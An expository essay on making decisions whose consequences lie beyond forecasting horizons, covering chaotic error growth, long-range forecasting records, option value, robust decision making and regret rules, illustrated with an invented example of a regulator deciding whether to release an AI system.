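# Making decisions whose consequences lie beyond the reach of forecasting

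## Where forecasting stops and decisions still have to be made

Many decisions have consequences that last longer than anyone can forecast. A government that draws a border, buries nuclear waste or licenses a new technology can predict a good deal about the next year, something about the next ten and very little about the next hundred, although the border or the waste may still be there. Decision theorists and policy analysts have proposed four main ways to choose in such cases: keep options open, pick a policy that does tolerably well in many futures, take precautions against the worst, or give distant effects less weight. Companies and governments now face this problem when they decide how fast to build and release artificial intelligence (AI), since some effects of those decisions may last for generations.

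The *predictability horizon* of a quantity is the time beyond which forecasts of it are no better than a guess or a base rate (how often such things usually happen). Different quantities in the same system can have different horizons. For example, we can forecast that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day that month.

### How fast a small error grows

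Weather offers the clearest account of why horizons exist. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two states of it that start out almost alike soon draw apart, and in the simplest picture the gap between them grows exponentially. If a forecaster's measurements miss the true state by a small amount ε, the error after a time t is roughly ε multiplied by e^(λt), where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the horizon:

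T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, sets the time scale for forecasting. In the three-equation model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, λ is about 0.91, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 of the model's time units. Conventional forecasting methods usually lose their skill quickly beyond that point, according to *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024), though machine-learned imitations of the model have predicted its behavior for longer.

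Forecast horizons are hard to extend because they grow only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors double every two days, a tenfold improvement in the measurements extends the horizon by only 2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 days. A second tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days.

Even this is too optimistic for the real atmosphere, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. An error the size of a single cloud doubles much sooner than an error the size of a storm system, then spreads to larger scales. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in conventional, physics-based models, smaller starting errors grow faster, so better measurement brings diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the error once adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and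 so on. The total gain can never exceed four days, however good the instruments become.

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The idea that fast-growing small errors impose such a limit comes from a 1969 paper by Lorenz, but the figure is older. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Later estimates from better models are a little longer, at around 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

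Vonich and Hakim then tested the limit using GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the actual weather, and made many small adjustments to the starting state to shrink the error. This reduced the error ten days out by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill out to 33.

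No forecaster could have done this at the time, since the method requires knowing the weather in advance. It is meant to show that some starting state gives a good four-week forecast, which should be impossible if the atmosphere becomes unpredictable after two weeks. The result is open to doubt, partly because the fitting covered nearly the whole period over which the skill appeared. Also, when Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting states to a different machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the error four days out fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

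Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason why GraphCast may be a poor instrument for measuring how predictable the atmosphere is. Machine-learned weather models mostly lack the explosive growth of tiny errors. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the errors that come with them. In their tests, the version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time forecast usefully for 9.3 days. The version that steps an hour at a time was useful for only 2.0 days, and its error growth was much closer to that of a physics-based model. Vonich and Hakim instead take the lack of explosive error growth as a hint that small errors disturb the large-scale weather less than theory has held. The dispute remains open, even though the atmosphere is the best-measured chaotic system there is.

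### How far ahead people have forecast

Nobody has measured a λ for politics or technology. The alternative is to record people's forecasts and wait to see whether they come true, but few researchers have waited long. Old forecasts are often little help because many were too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains.

The best long-range record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997 he asked professionals for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In both years the forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to openly declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they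 also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The first round had 13 forecasters, including 4 specialists in nuclear weapons. The second had 34, including 11 nuclear specialists and 9 specialists in border conflict.

Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, always predicting no change and always stating the base rate.

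| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons, even at 25 years. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear within that time and 9% to those that did not; generalists gave 52% and 13%. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, adds that the specialists' lead grew as forecasts reached further ahead. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the engineering needed for a bomb is well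 understood, unlike the politics that moves a border. Their explanation seems right, though their data cannot prove it. A forecaster could do well on nuclear weapons by asking whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its survival was at stake, and whether outsiders could reassure or pressure it into stopping.

Tetlock and colleagues extended the error curves and estimate that border forecasts will be no better than a coin toss just after 50 years, while nuclear forecasts will still be better than one after a century. The base rate is the tougher test in the definition of a horizon, and the border forecasters barely beat it at 25 years (0.15 to 0.17). But the researchers calculated that base rate with hindsight, and nobody could have known it in 1997.

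This evidence is encouraging but thin. The samples were tiny, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a better chance of being right. The 1997 group also estimated the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists put it at 5% over ten years and the others at 13%. Over fifty years, the estimates were 29% and 30%, so the specialists' knowledge no longer made a difference to their answers.

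Small yearly risks are also hard to forecast because they compound. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, independently, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Over fifty years, a yearly risk of 0.5% comes to 22%, and a yearly risk of 1% to 39%. It is hard to see how anyone could distinguish those yearly risks from a few decades of history, and a forecaster who cannot do so cannot tell whether the fifty-year risk is 22% or 39%.

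### Forecasts of AI

AI changes much faster than borders do, and forecasters have a worse record on it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them domain experts and others "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on short-range questions). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

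Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups erred the other way on climate technology, so these results don't show that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the true figure was $7.50.

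The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports two further results that bear on longer horizons. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-range questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on the risks of the coming century, so the tournament does not yet show whose long-range estimates to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, left the two sides about as far apart as before.

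Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board are even harder to judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 study from RAND, an American policy research organisation, reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It found that the predicted dates had become much earlier. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But the answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the "full automation of labor", the median answer was 2116, 69 years later.

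When a forecast date moves 37 years closer in six years, the forecasts may be becoming more accurate, or the forecasters may be following the news. Nobody can check which, because none of these forecasts has come due yet. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to treat them as scenarios worth preparing for, not as estimates to optimise around.

Forecasters also disagree widely. In early 2026, some credible ones, including leaders of the laboratories that build the most capable models, publicly predicted artificial general intelligence within one to four years. People who think today's methods will run into basic limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research would help narrow the range, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data are proprietary to the laboratories.

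Computers extended how far ahead meteorologists could forecast the weather, and AI systems that make forecasts might do the same for politics and technology. But a good record on questions that come due within months would not be enough to show that they had. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events, and that warning applies to machines as much as to people.

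The horizon could also shrink. In the weather formula, halving the starting error adds only one doubling time to the horizon, because the error is inside the logarithm, while doubling the growth rate λ cuts the horizon in half. The formula is only an analogy for society, but if AI speeds up the changes that forecasters are trying to predict, the horizon could get shorter even as forecasters improve.

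### Risk, deep uncertainty and unawareness

Not knowing what will happen can mean several things. One is *risk*, where every possible outcome and its probability are known, as in roulette. Standard decision theory handles risk well.

People face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of the system, or the value of the outcomes. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives climate change adaptation as a common example. AI also fits the description. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI's timing and dangers.

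*Unawareness* is a more severe problem, in which some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Tetlock's list of candidate nuclear powers included Ukraine and Kazakhstan in 1997 but not in 1988, when both were still part of the Soviet Union. When it broke up three years later, both had Soviet warheads on their soil. A forecaster in 1988 could have given excellent probabilities for every country on the list without considering whether these two would become nuclear powers, which turned out to be an important question.

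### Why an unforecastable outcome can still depend on a choice

People can affect outcomes that nobody can forecast. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. This growth ruins forecasts, but it also applies to differences that people make on purpose. Someone who burns a field today probably changes which storms occur next month, though no one can say which storms or whether the change is for better or worse.

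In a case like the burnt field, there seems to be no reason to expect good effects more than bad ones. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*. Other choices shift the odds in a direction that people can at least argue about, just as loading a die changes how often sixes come up without letting anyone predict the next throw. A choice can also have effects beyond the forecasting horizon by creating something that lasts. A country that builds nuclear weapons cannot foresee the crises of the next half-century, but it can be fairly sure that it will still have the weapons when they come. A state of affairs that persists and is very hard to change is called *lock-in*, and it is the main reason to think that present decisions about AI could still matter long after their effects become impossible to trace.

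### A regulator's choice

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a company has built a new kind of AI system, and a regulator can Release it to everyone, Stage the release (a few users first, more later), or Hold it back. Within the forecasting horizon, the gains are certain: 10 for Release, 6 for Stage and 0 for Hold, in arbitrary units of social value.

The larger stakes lie fifty years ahead and depend on which of four states of the world is true. The system may be benign, it may do some good and some damage, or it may do lasting harm. In the fourth state, a developer elsewhere puts a dangerous system into use before this one has spread.

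| | Near-term gain | Benign | Mixed | Harmful | Unsafe rival moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 100 | 20 | −200 | 40 |
| Stage | 6 | 70 | 30 | −40 | 10 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Release has the best and the worst outcomes. Staging gives up some of the benefit but lets the regulator catch some of the harm while there are still few users. Holding back avoids any damage from this system but leaves the country with nothing to counter the rival's. The table is what Helgeson calls a state-consequence matrix, with a row for each act and a column for each state. It makes the simplifying assumption that the regulator's choice does not change how likely each state is.

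The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Here the certain near-term gain comes on top:

Expected value = near-term gain + Σ (probability of state × payoff in that state)

Suppose the regulator's advisers put the probabilities at 0.60 for benign, 0.20 for mixed, 0.10 for harmful and 0.10 for the unsafe rival. Then:

- Release: 10 + 60 + 4 − 20 + 4 = 58
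- Stage: 6 + 42 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 51
- Hold: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 10 = −10

Release wins. Now suppose the advisers have been slightly too hopeful, and five percentage points belong under harmful instead of benign. The probabilities become 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the values change:

- Release: 10 + 55 + 4 − 30 + 4 = 43
- Stage: 6 + 38.5 + 6 − 6 + 1 = 45.5
- Hold: still −10

Stage comes out ahead of Release. It overtakes Release once about 3.7 points have moved, because each point lowers Release by 3 units and Stage by only 1.1.

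No forecasting record supports that kind of precision at fifty years. Tetlock's forecasters gave their answers in steps of ten points. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters differed by an average of fifteen points over what AI would achieve within three years, and both groups' forecasts were too low. However careful they are, the regulator's advisers might not know whether the chance of lasting harm is 10% or 15%, and with these payoffs that difference determines whether to choose Release or Stage. The table also leaves out any state of the world that none of the advisers has thought of.

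## Keeping options open until more is known

The regulator's advisers compared three options as though the choice had to be final, but a decision-maker can often wait. Since the 1970s, economists have argued that this matters a great deal for irreversible choices, those that are impossible or very difficult to undo. When better information is on its way, an irreversible choice is justified now only if it has a positive expected value and is worth more than waiting to choose with that information. Acting irreversibly destroys what economists call *option value*, the value of being able to choose later.

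The idea comes from two papers on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners commonly replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then compare the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore what they could learn by waiting.

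### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology would yield benefits of 10 in each of two periods, with a 25% chance that it also does damage of 30 per period. Payoffs in the second period count for 0.9 times as much as payoffs in the first. Once the regulator releases the technology, nobody can withdraw it. Researchers will discover by the start of the second period whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it. (The answer can change if only use would reveal the harm.)

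Each period of use has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5. The regulator's possible plans are then worth:

- Release now: 2.5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.75
- Wait one period, learn the truth and release only if safe: 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75
- Wait one period, learn nothing and release anyway: 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25
- Never release: 0

Waiting to learn the truth is worth 2 more than releasing now, which has an expected payoff of 4.75. By waiting, the regulator gives up the first period's expected payoff of 2.5 but avoids a 25% chance of losing 20 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.25 × 20 = 4.5. A regulator who thinks the choice is now or never will release, because 4.75 is more than 0.

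In this example, the regulator should release now if the chance of harm is below about 21%. If the chance is above 33%, releasing now has a negative expected value, so the regulator should hold back even without considering option value. Option value therefore changes the first-period decision only when the chance of harm is between about 21% and 33%.

### What the information is worth

Arrow and Fisher called the value of learning *quasi-option value*, to distinguish it from an older concept of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, made its meaning more precise. It is the value of information to someone who has not yet acted irreversibly:

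Quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning

In the example this is 6.75 − 2.25 = 4.5. In the second period, the informed regulator gets 10 if the technology is safe and 0 if it is not, an average of 7.5. The uninformed regulator's best choice is to release, for an average of 2.5. The difference is 5, or 4.5 after discounting. It can never be negative, because someone who learns the truth first can choose the best act for each state of the world instead of one act for all of them.

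Waiting may not be the best choice even when quasi-option value is positive. In 1984, the economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative because waiting has drawbacks.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote a standard 1994 book on business investment, measure option value differently. They take the best a decision-maker can do when waiting and learning are possible, and subtract the best they could do if the choice were now or never. The two measures are not equivalent, as Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?*. That paper extends other economists' earlier correction of Fisher (1997), who argued for equivalence in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Traeger also separates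 out a *simple option value*, the value of being able to act later even without learning anything.

| Measure | What to subtract | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | Waiting without learning, from waiting with learning | 6.75 − 2.25 = 4.5 |
| Simple option value | Never acting, from waiting without learning | 2.25 − 0 = 2.25 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | Best now-or-never plan, from best plan with learning | 6.75 − 4.75 = 2.0 |

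By Traeger's rule, the regulator should act now only if the value of acting now, compared with never acting, exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 4.75 is less than 4.5 + 2.25 = 6.75, so the regulator should wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure leads to the same decision and directly gives the net gain from waiting, which is 2.

Quasi-option value corrects an analysis that has left out the later choice. Fisher and Hanemann warn against adding it as an extra benefit to a complete analysis. For instance, the payoffs in the Stage row of the regulator's earlier table already include the value of being able to stop early, so adding an option value would count it twice.

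### How good an investment must be

Dixit and Pindyck ask how far the benefits of an irreversible investment must exceed its cost before a firm should go ahead. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the answer as a trade-off. A firm can pay a cost C at any time for a project worth V, and V keeps changing unpredictably. If the firm holds out for a higher V, it makes a larger profit but probably has to wait longer for it. When V changes by random percentages, the firm should invest once V reaches

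V* = C × β / (β − 1)

where β is the solution greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0. In this equation σ is the volatility of V, α is its expected growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. More volatility makes β smaller and so raises the threshold V*. With a discount rate of 5% and no expected growth, the firm should wait until the benefits are 1.37 times the cost if volatility is 10%, 1.86 times if it is 20%, and 3.30 times if it is 40%. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel had already found that it could be best to wait until benefits were twice the cost, under quite ordinary assumptions.

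Economists have produced few estimates of option value for public decisions, and the results differ. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. There are too few studies to assume that option value will be large or small in a new case.

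There is better evidence that people take the logic into account. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the prediction can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady from one period to the next. Hanemann found that some of the standard conclusions also need changing when a decision-maker can develop only part of a site.

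### When waiting is worthwhile

The case for waiting holds only if the choice is irreversible, information will arrive in time, and someone will be able and willing to use it.

Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's chapter points out that a new forest may grow where farmers cleared an old one, although its ecology will be different. Suppose the regulator could recall a harmful technology after the first period at a cost of c. Releasing now would then be worth 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × c), which is more than the 6.75 from waiting as long as c is less than about 11. So a regulator who can arrange a cheap recall need not wait. (Sometimes holding back is hard to undo as well, which weakens the case for waiting further.)

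Waiting must also be likely enough to reveal the truth. If the researchers had only a 50% chance of discovering it by the second period, waiting would be worth 2.25 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 4.5, slightly less than releasing now. Waiting is better only if the chance is above 56%. The OECD's chapter describes the extreme case, in which delay gains nothing because the ignorance can't be resolved.

Waiting can still help when the consequences lie beyond the forecasting horizon, because the horizon moves forward as time passes. Tetlock's forecasters were much more accurate about borders 5 years ahead than 25, partly because less can change in five years. A government whose choice depends on where a border will be in 25 years would do much better to wait 20 years, if it can keep the option open that long. Waiting one year would gain it little. Much the same is true of the regulator's fifty-year stakes, unless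 early signs reveal which state of the world is the true one.

Waiting can also reveal possibilities that nobody had considered. A planner in 1988 who postponed a decision about nuclear security until 1992 would have known to consider Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The usual calculation of quasi-option value leaves out this kind of learning because it averages only over states of the world that someone has already listed. It may therefore understate the value of flexibility, but nobody can say by how much.

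### Whether later decision-makers will choose well

Fisher and Hanemann assume that whoever makes the second decision makes it optimally. A critic can object that a later government might be less competent, more beholden to the industry it regulates, or forced to decide in the middle of a crisis. Keeping the option open would then leave the decision to someone who would decide less well.

Doubts about later decision-makers reduce the value of keeping an option open but do not necessarily eliminate it. In the two-period example, the later regulator might ignore the evidence and release the technology anyway. Waiting is still better than releasing now if the chance of this is below 44%. If the danger is instead that the later regulator will refuse to release even a safe technology, waiting is better if the chance of that is below 30%.

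Defenders of waiting can add that today's decision-makers have biases too, and that an irreversible choice makes their mistakes permanent. Those who wait can also limit the damage a successor might do by setting rules in advance for what evidence would permit release and who would assess it. Such rules help against bad motives but are less useful against surprises, since they may not fit a danger that nobody has yet imagined. The objection is strongest, and committing now may be right, when today's decision-makers have good reason to expect worse successors and the good choice is already fairly clear.

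### Whether waiting ever ends

Another objection is that there is always more to learn, so option value can justify putting off a decision forever. A regulator could answer every request for approval by asking for one more study.

Using the theory to rule out every irreversible act would be a misuse of it. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible act may still be the right one, and that its irreversibility should be weighed as a cost against its benefits. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) shows that a firm should invest when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the two-period example, deferring costs 2.5 and the information is worth 4.5, so the regulator should wait. Once the researchers have shown that the technology is safe, there is nothing more to learn, and further delay would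 give up the whole benefit of 10. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, uncertainty never goes away, but the threshold for investing is still finite, and the firm should invest when that threshold is reached.

This answers the objection to the theory, but a regulator can still misuse the theory. Officials who expect to be blamed for harm but not for missed benefits may keep finding reasons to wait. To guard against this, a regulator can say before a delay begins what it expects to learn, by when, and which results would lead it to approve or refuse. If it cannot say what it expects to learn, it has no good reason to think keeping the option open justifies the delay.

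### Firms deciding whether to adopt AI

Companies face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether to build AI into their work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Full deployment brings benefits at once, but the firm cannot recover the cost, and its system benefits only partly from later improvements in AI. If the firm waits, it can see how capable AI becomes before paying. A pilot costs a little and produces no immediate income, but the firm learns skills, such as preparing data and checking the system's output, that make later deployment more valuable.

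Tewari shows that greater uncertainty about AI progress raises the value of both waiting and piloting, provided that average expected progress stays the same. The value of deploying now does not change. This follows from the shape of the payoffs. In simplified form, a firm that has waited or run a pilot will later receive

max(kM − I, 0)

where k is the firm's skill at using AI, M is how capable AI has become, and I is the cost of deployment. If M is low, the firm does not deploy and gets nothing. If M is high, it deploys, and its profit rises with M. On a graph, this payoff is flat at first and then slopes upward, which makes it *convex*. When M varies more widely around the same average, the firm gains from the better outcomes but can lose no more from the worse ones, so its average payoff rises. A firm that has already deployed has a straight-line payoff, so its gains and losses from the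 wider variation cancel out.

In Tewari's illustrative example, AI capability today is 1 and the firm's skill is 0.8, or 1.2 after a pilot. Full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12. The discount factor is 0.95, and a system deployed today would capture 20% of later progress. AI capability next period averages 1.8 in both rows of the table below.

| AI capability next period | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
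|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6 | −0.098 | 0.412 | 0.038 |

The regulator's example works the same way. If the possible damage were twice as large but half as likely, releasing now would still be worth 4.75, but waiting to learn the truth would be worth 7.875 instead of 6.75.

Tewari finds that even under uncertainty, a pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. An impressive demonstration that teaches the firm nothing lasting is therefore a poor investment. Deploying now can be better than either if the system is easy to upgrade. In one of Tewari's examples, which has the same average progress as the second row above but less variation, waiting is worth 0.014, a pilot is worth 0.117, and immediately deploying a system that captures 80% of later progress is worth 0.358.

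Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and these numbers are illustrations, not estimates of real returns. Some evidence does suggest that firms behave this way. In a 2026 study that Tewari cites, Gandhi and colleagues found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. They attribute this partly to the value of waiting.

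When firms compete, one that delays may lose customers or access to data. Tewari subtracts these losses from the value of waiting and of piloting, which makes early deployment more likely. But the model leaves out how rivals respond to one another and any harm to people outside the firm. A company that uses it to time deployment could therefore be right about its own profits and still move too early for everyone else.

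## Choosing policies that do tolerably well in many futures

Some decisions cannot wait until the uncertainty clears. A water agency may have to decide this year whether to build a recycling plant, without knowing how much rain will fall in 2040. It can ask under which conditions each of its plans would fail, rather than which future is most likely. It can then look for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it may not be the best policy for any of them.

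Policy analysts more often settle on a best estimate of the future and look for the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that when forecasts are poor, this leads either to overconfidence or to deadlock as people dispute the forecast instead of the policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust. People who disagree about the future can still agree on a policy if it works under all of their assumptions.

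### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000. Lempert and colleagues illustrate it with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It had not considered climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it test the plan.

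The participants begin by listing what they cannot predict, which policies they could choose and what they want to achieve. They also specify a computer model that connects the three. In this case, the unknowns included the future climate, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its own recycling targets. The plan counted as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.

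Next, the analysts run each policy through many combinations of assumptions. They tried the 2005 plan in 200 futures, and it failed in about 120 of them.

They then use statistics to look for what the failures have in common. Three of the six uncertain quantities mattered: a fall in precipitation of at least 10%, a drop of at least 3% in the rain that seeps into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. Costs were high only when all three occurred together. The agency's managers then had only to decide whether that combination was plausible enough to prepare for, and no longer had to agree on a climate forecast.

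Finally, the analysts redesign the plan and compare the versions. In one version, the agency made the same early investments but checked every five years whether the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a preset threshold, and took corrective action if it had. This alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also added recycling and stored surplus water from wet years. That version failed in 25 futures. Further measures would have prevented almost all the failures, but they were harder to carry out. Analysts can then repeat the cycle, looking for futures in which the new plan fails.

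The same method exposed a hidden assumption in a debate about terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government guaranteed insurers against losses from very large attacks. In the 2007 debate that led Congress to renew the guarantee, its budget office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities across thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the level of compensation for uninsured owners and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses. If the two agencies had assumed almost any other level of compensation, they would have concluded that renewal would save taxpayers money.

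These success stories come from the method's developers. They show that the method can find a plan's weak points, but not that the resulting decisions turned out better. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) point out in *Tough enough?* that the method is too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects take decades to appear.

Applying this approach to AI is harder. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that cope with nearly all of them. A water agency can use a model of its own rivers and aquifers, while nobody has an equally well-grounded model of how AI will change a society. Advocates reply that the model only has to compute what follows from each set of assumptions. But it still has to get those consequences roughly right, and running more scenarios does not correct its errors.

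### Plans with trigger points

The water agency's five-yearly check is a *trigger point*, a condition, chosen in advance, under which decision-makers change course. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways is a method for building whole plans this way. For each measure, planners work out under what conditions it would stop meeting their goals and which other measures they could then switch to. A coastal city might raise its dikes now and plan, once the sea has risen by half a metre, to choose between building a storm barrier and moving people inland. Planners draw all the routes on one map to see which early choices would rule out later ones.

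Adaptive policies combine robustness with option value. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, because regulators know little about them at first and the technologies keep changing. It also warns that companies may react to a rule by getting around it. A developer that knows which test result would trigger a restriction has a reason to make sure its systems never produce that result, whether or not they are safe. The trigger also has to be reached while there is still time to act. That is easier to arrange for sea level, which rises slowly and which anyone can measure, than for an AI system, whose dangers may develop quickly and out of sight.

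### Regret, thresholds and the regulator's table

Analysts still need a rule for comparing policies across futures. One common measure is *regret*, the gap between what a policy yields in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have yielded. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The next table applies this rule to the regulator's choice. Each cell gives the total payoff, including the near-term gain, with the regret in brackets.

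| | Benign | Mixed | Harmful | Unsafe rival moves first | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 110 (0) | 30 (6) | −190 (190) | 50 (0) | 190 |
| Stage | 76 (34) | 36 (0) | −34 (34) | 16 (34) | 34 |
| Hold | 0 (110) | 0 (36) | 0 (0) | −100 (150) | 150 |

Stage is the minimax regret choice by a wide margin. It is the best option only in the mixed state, but it is never more than 34 short of the best.

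Under *robust satisficing*, the regulator instead sets a threshold for an acceptable outcome and prefers the policy that meets it in the widest range of futures. If any total above −50 is acceptable, Stage passes in all four states, while Release fails when the system is harmful and Hold fails when the rival moves first. Maximin, which compares only the worst payoffs, would also choose Stage. The regulator can apply any of these rules without the probabilities that its advisers could not supply.

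*Info-gap analysis*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a policy stops being good enough. On the advisers' first estimate, Release was worth 58 and Stage 51. Each percentage point of probability wrongly placed on the benign state instead of the harmful one lowers those values by 3 and 1.1 respectively, and no other error of the same size would lower either value more. If the regulator requires an expected value of at least 30, Release can tolerate an error of about 9 points and Stage about 19. If the regulator requires at least 50, Release can tolerate 2.7 points and Stage only 0.9. Which policy is more robust therefore depends on the expected value the regulator requires, with Stage more robust below about 47 and Release above it.

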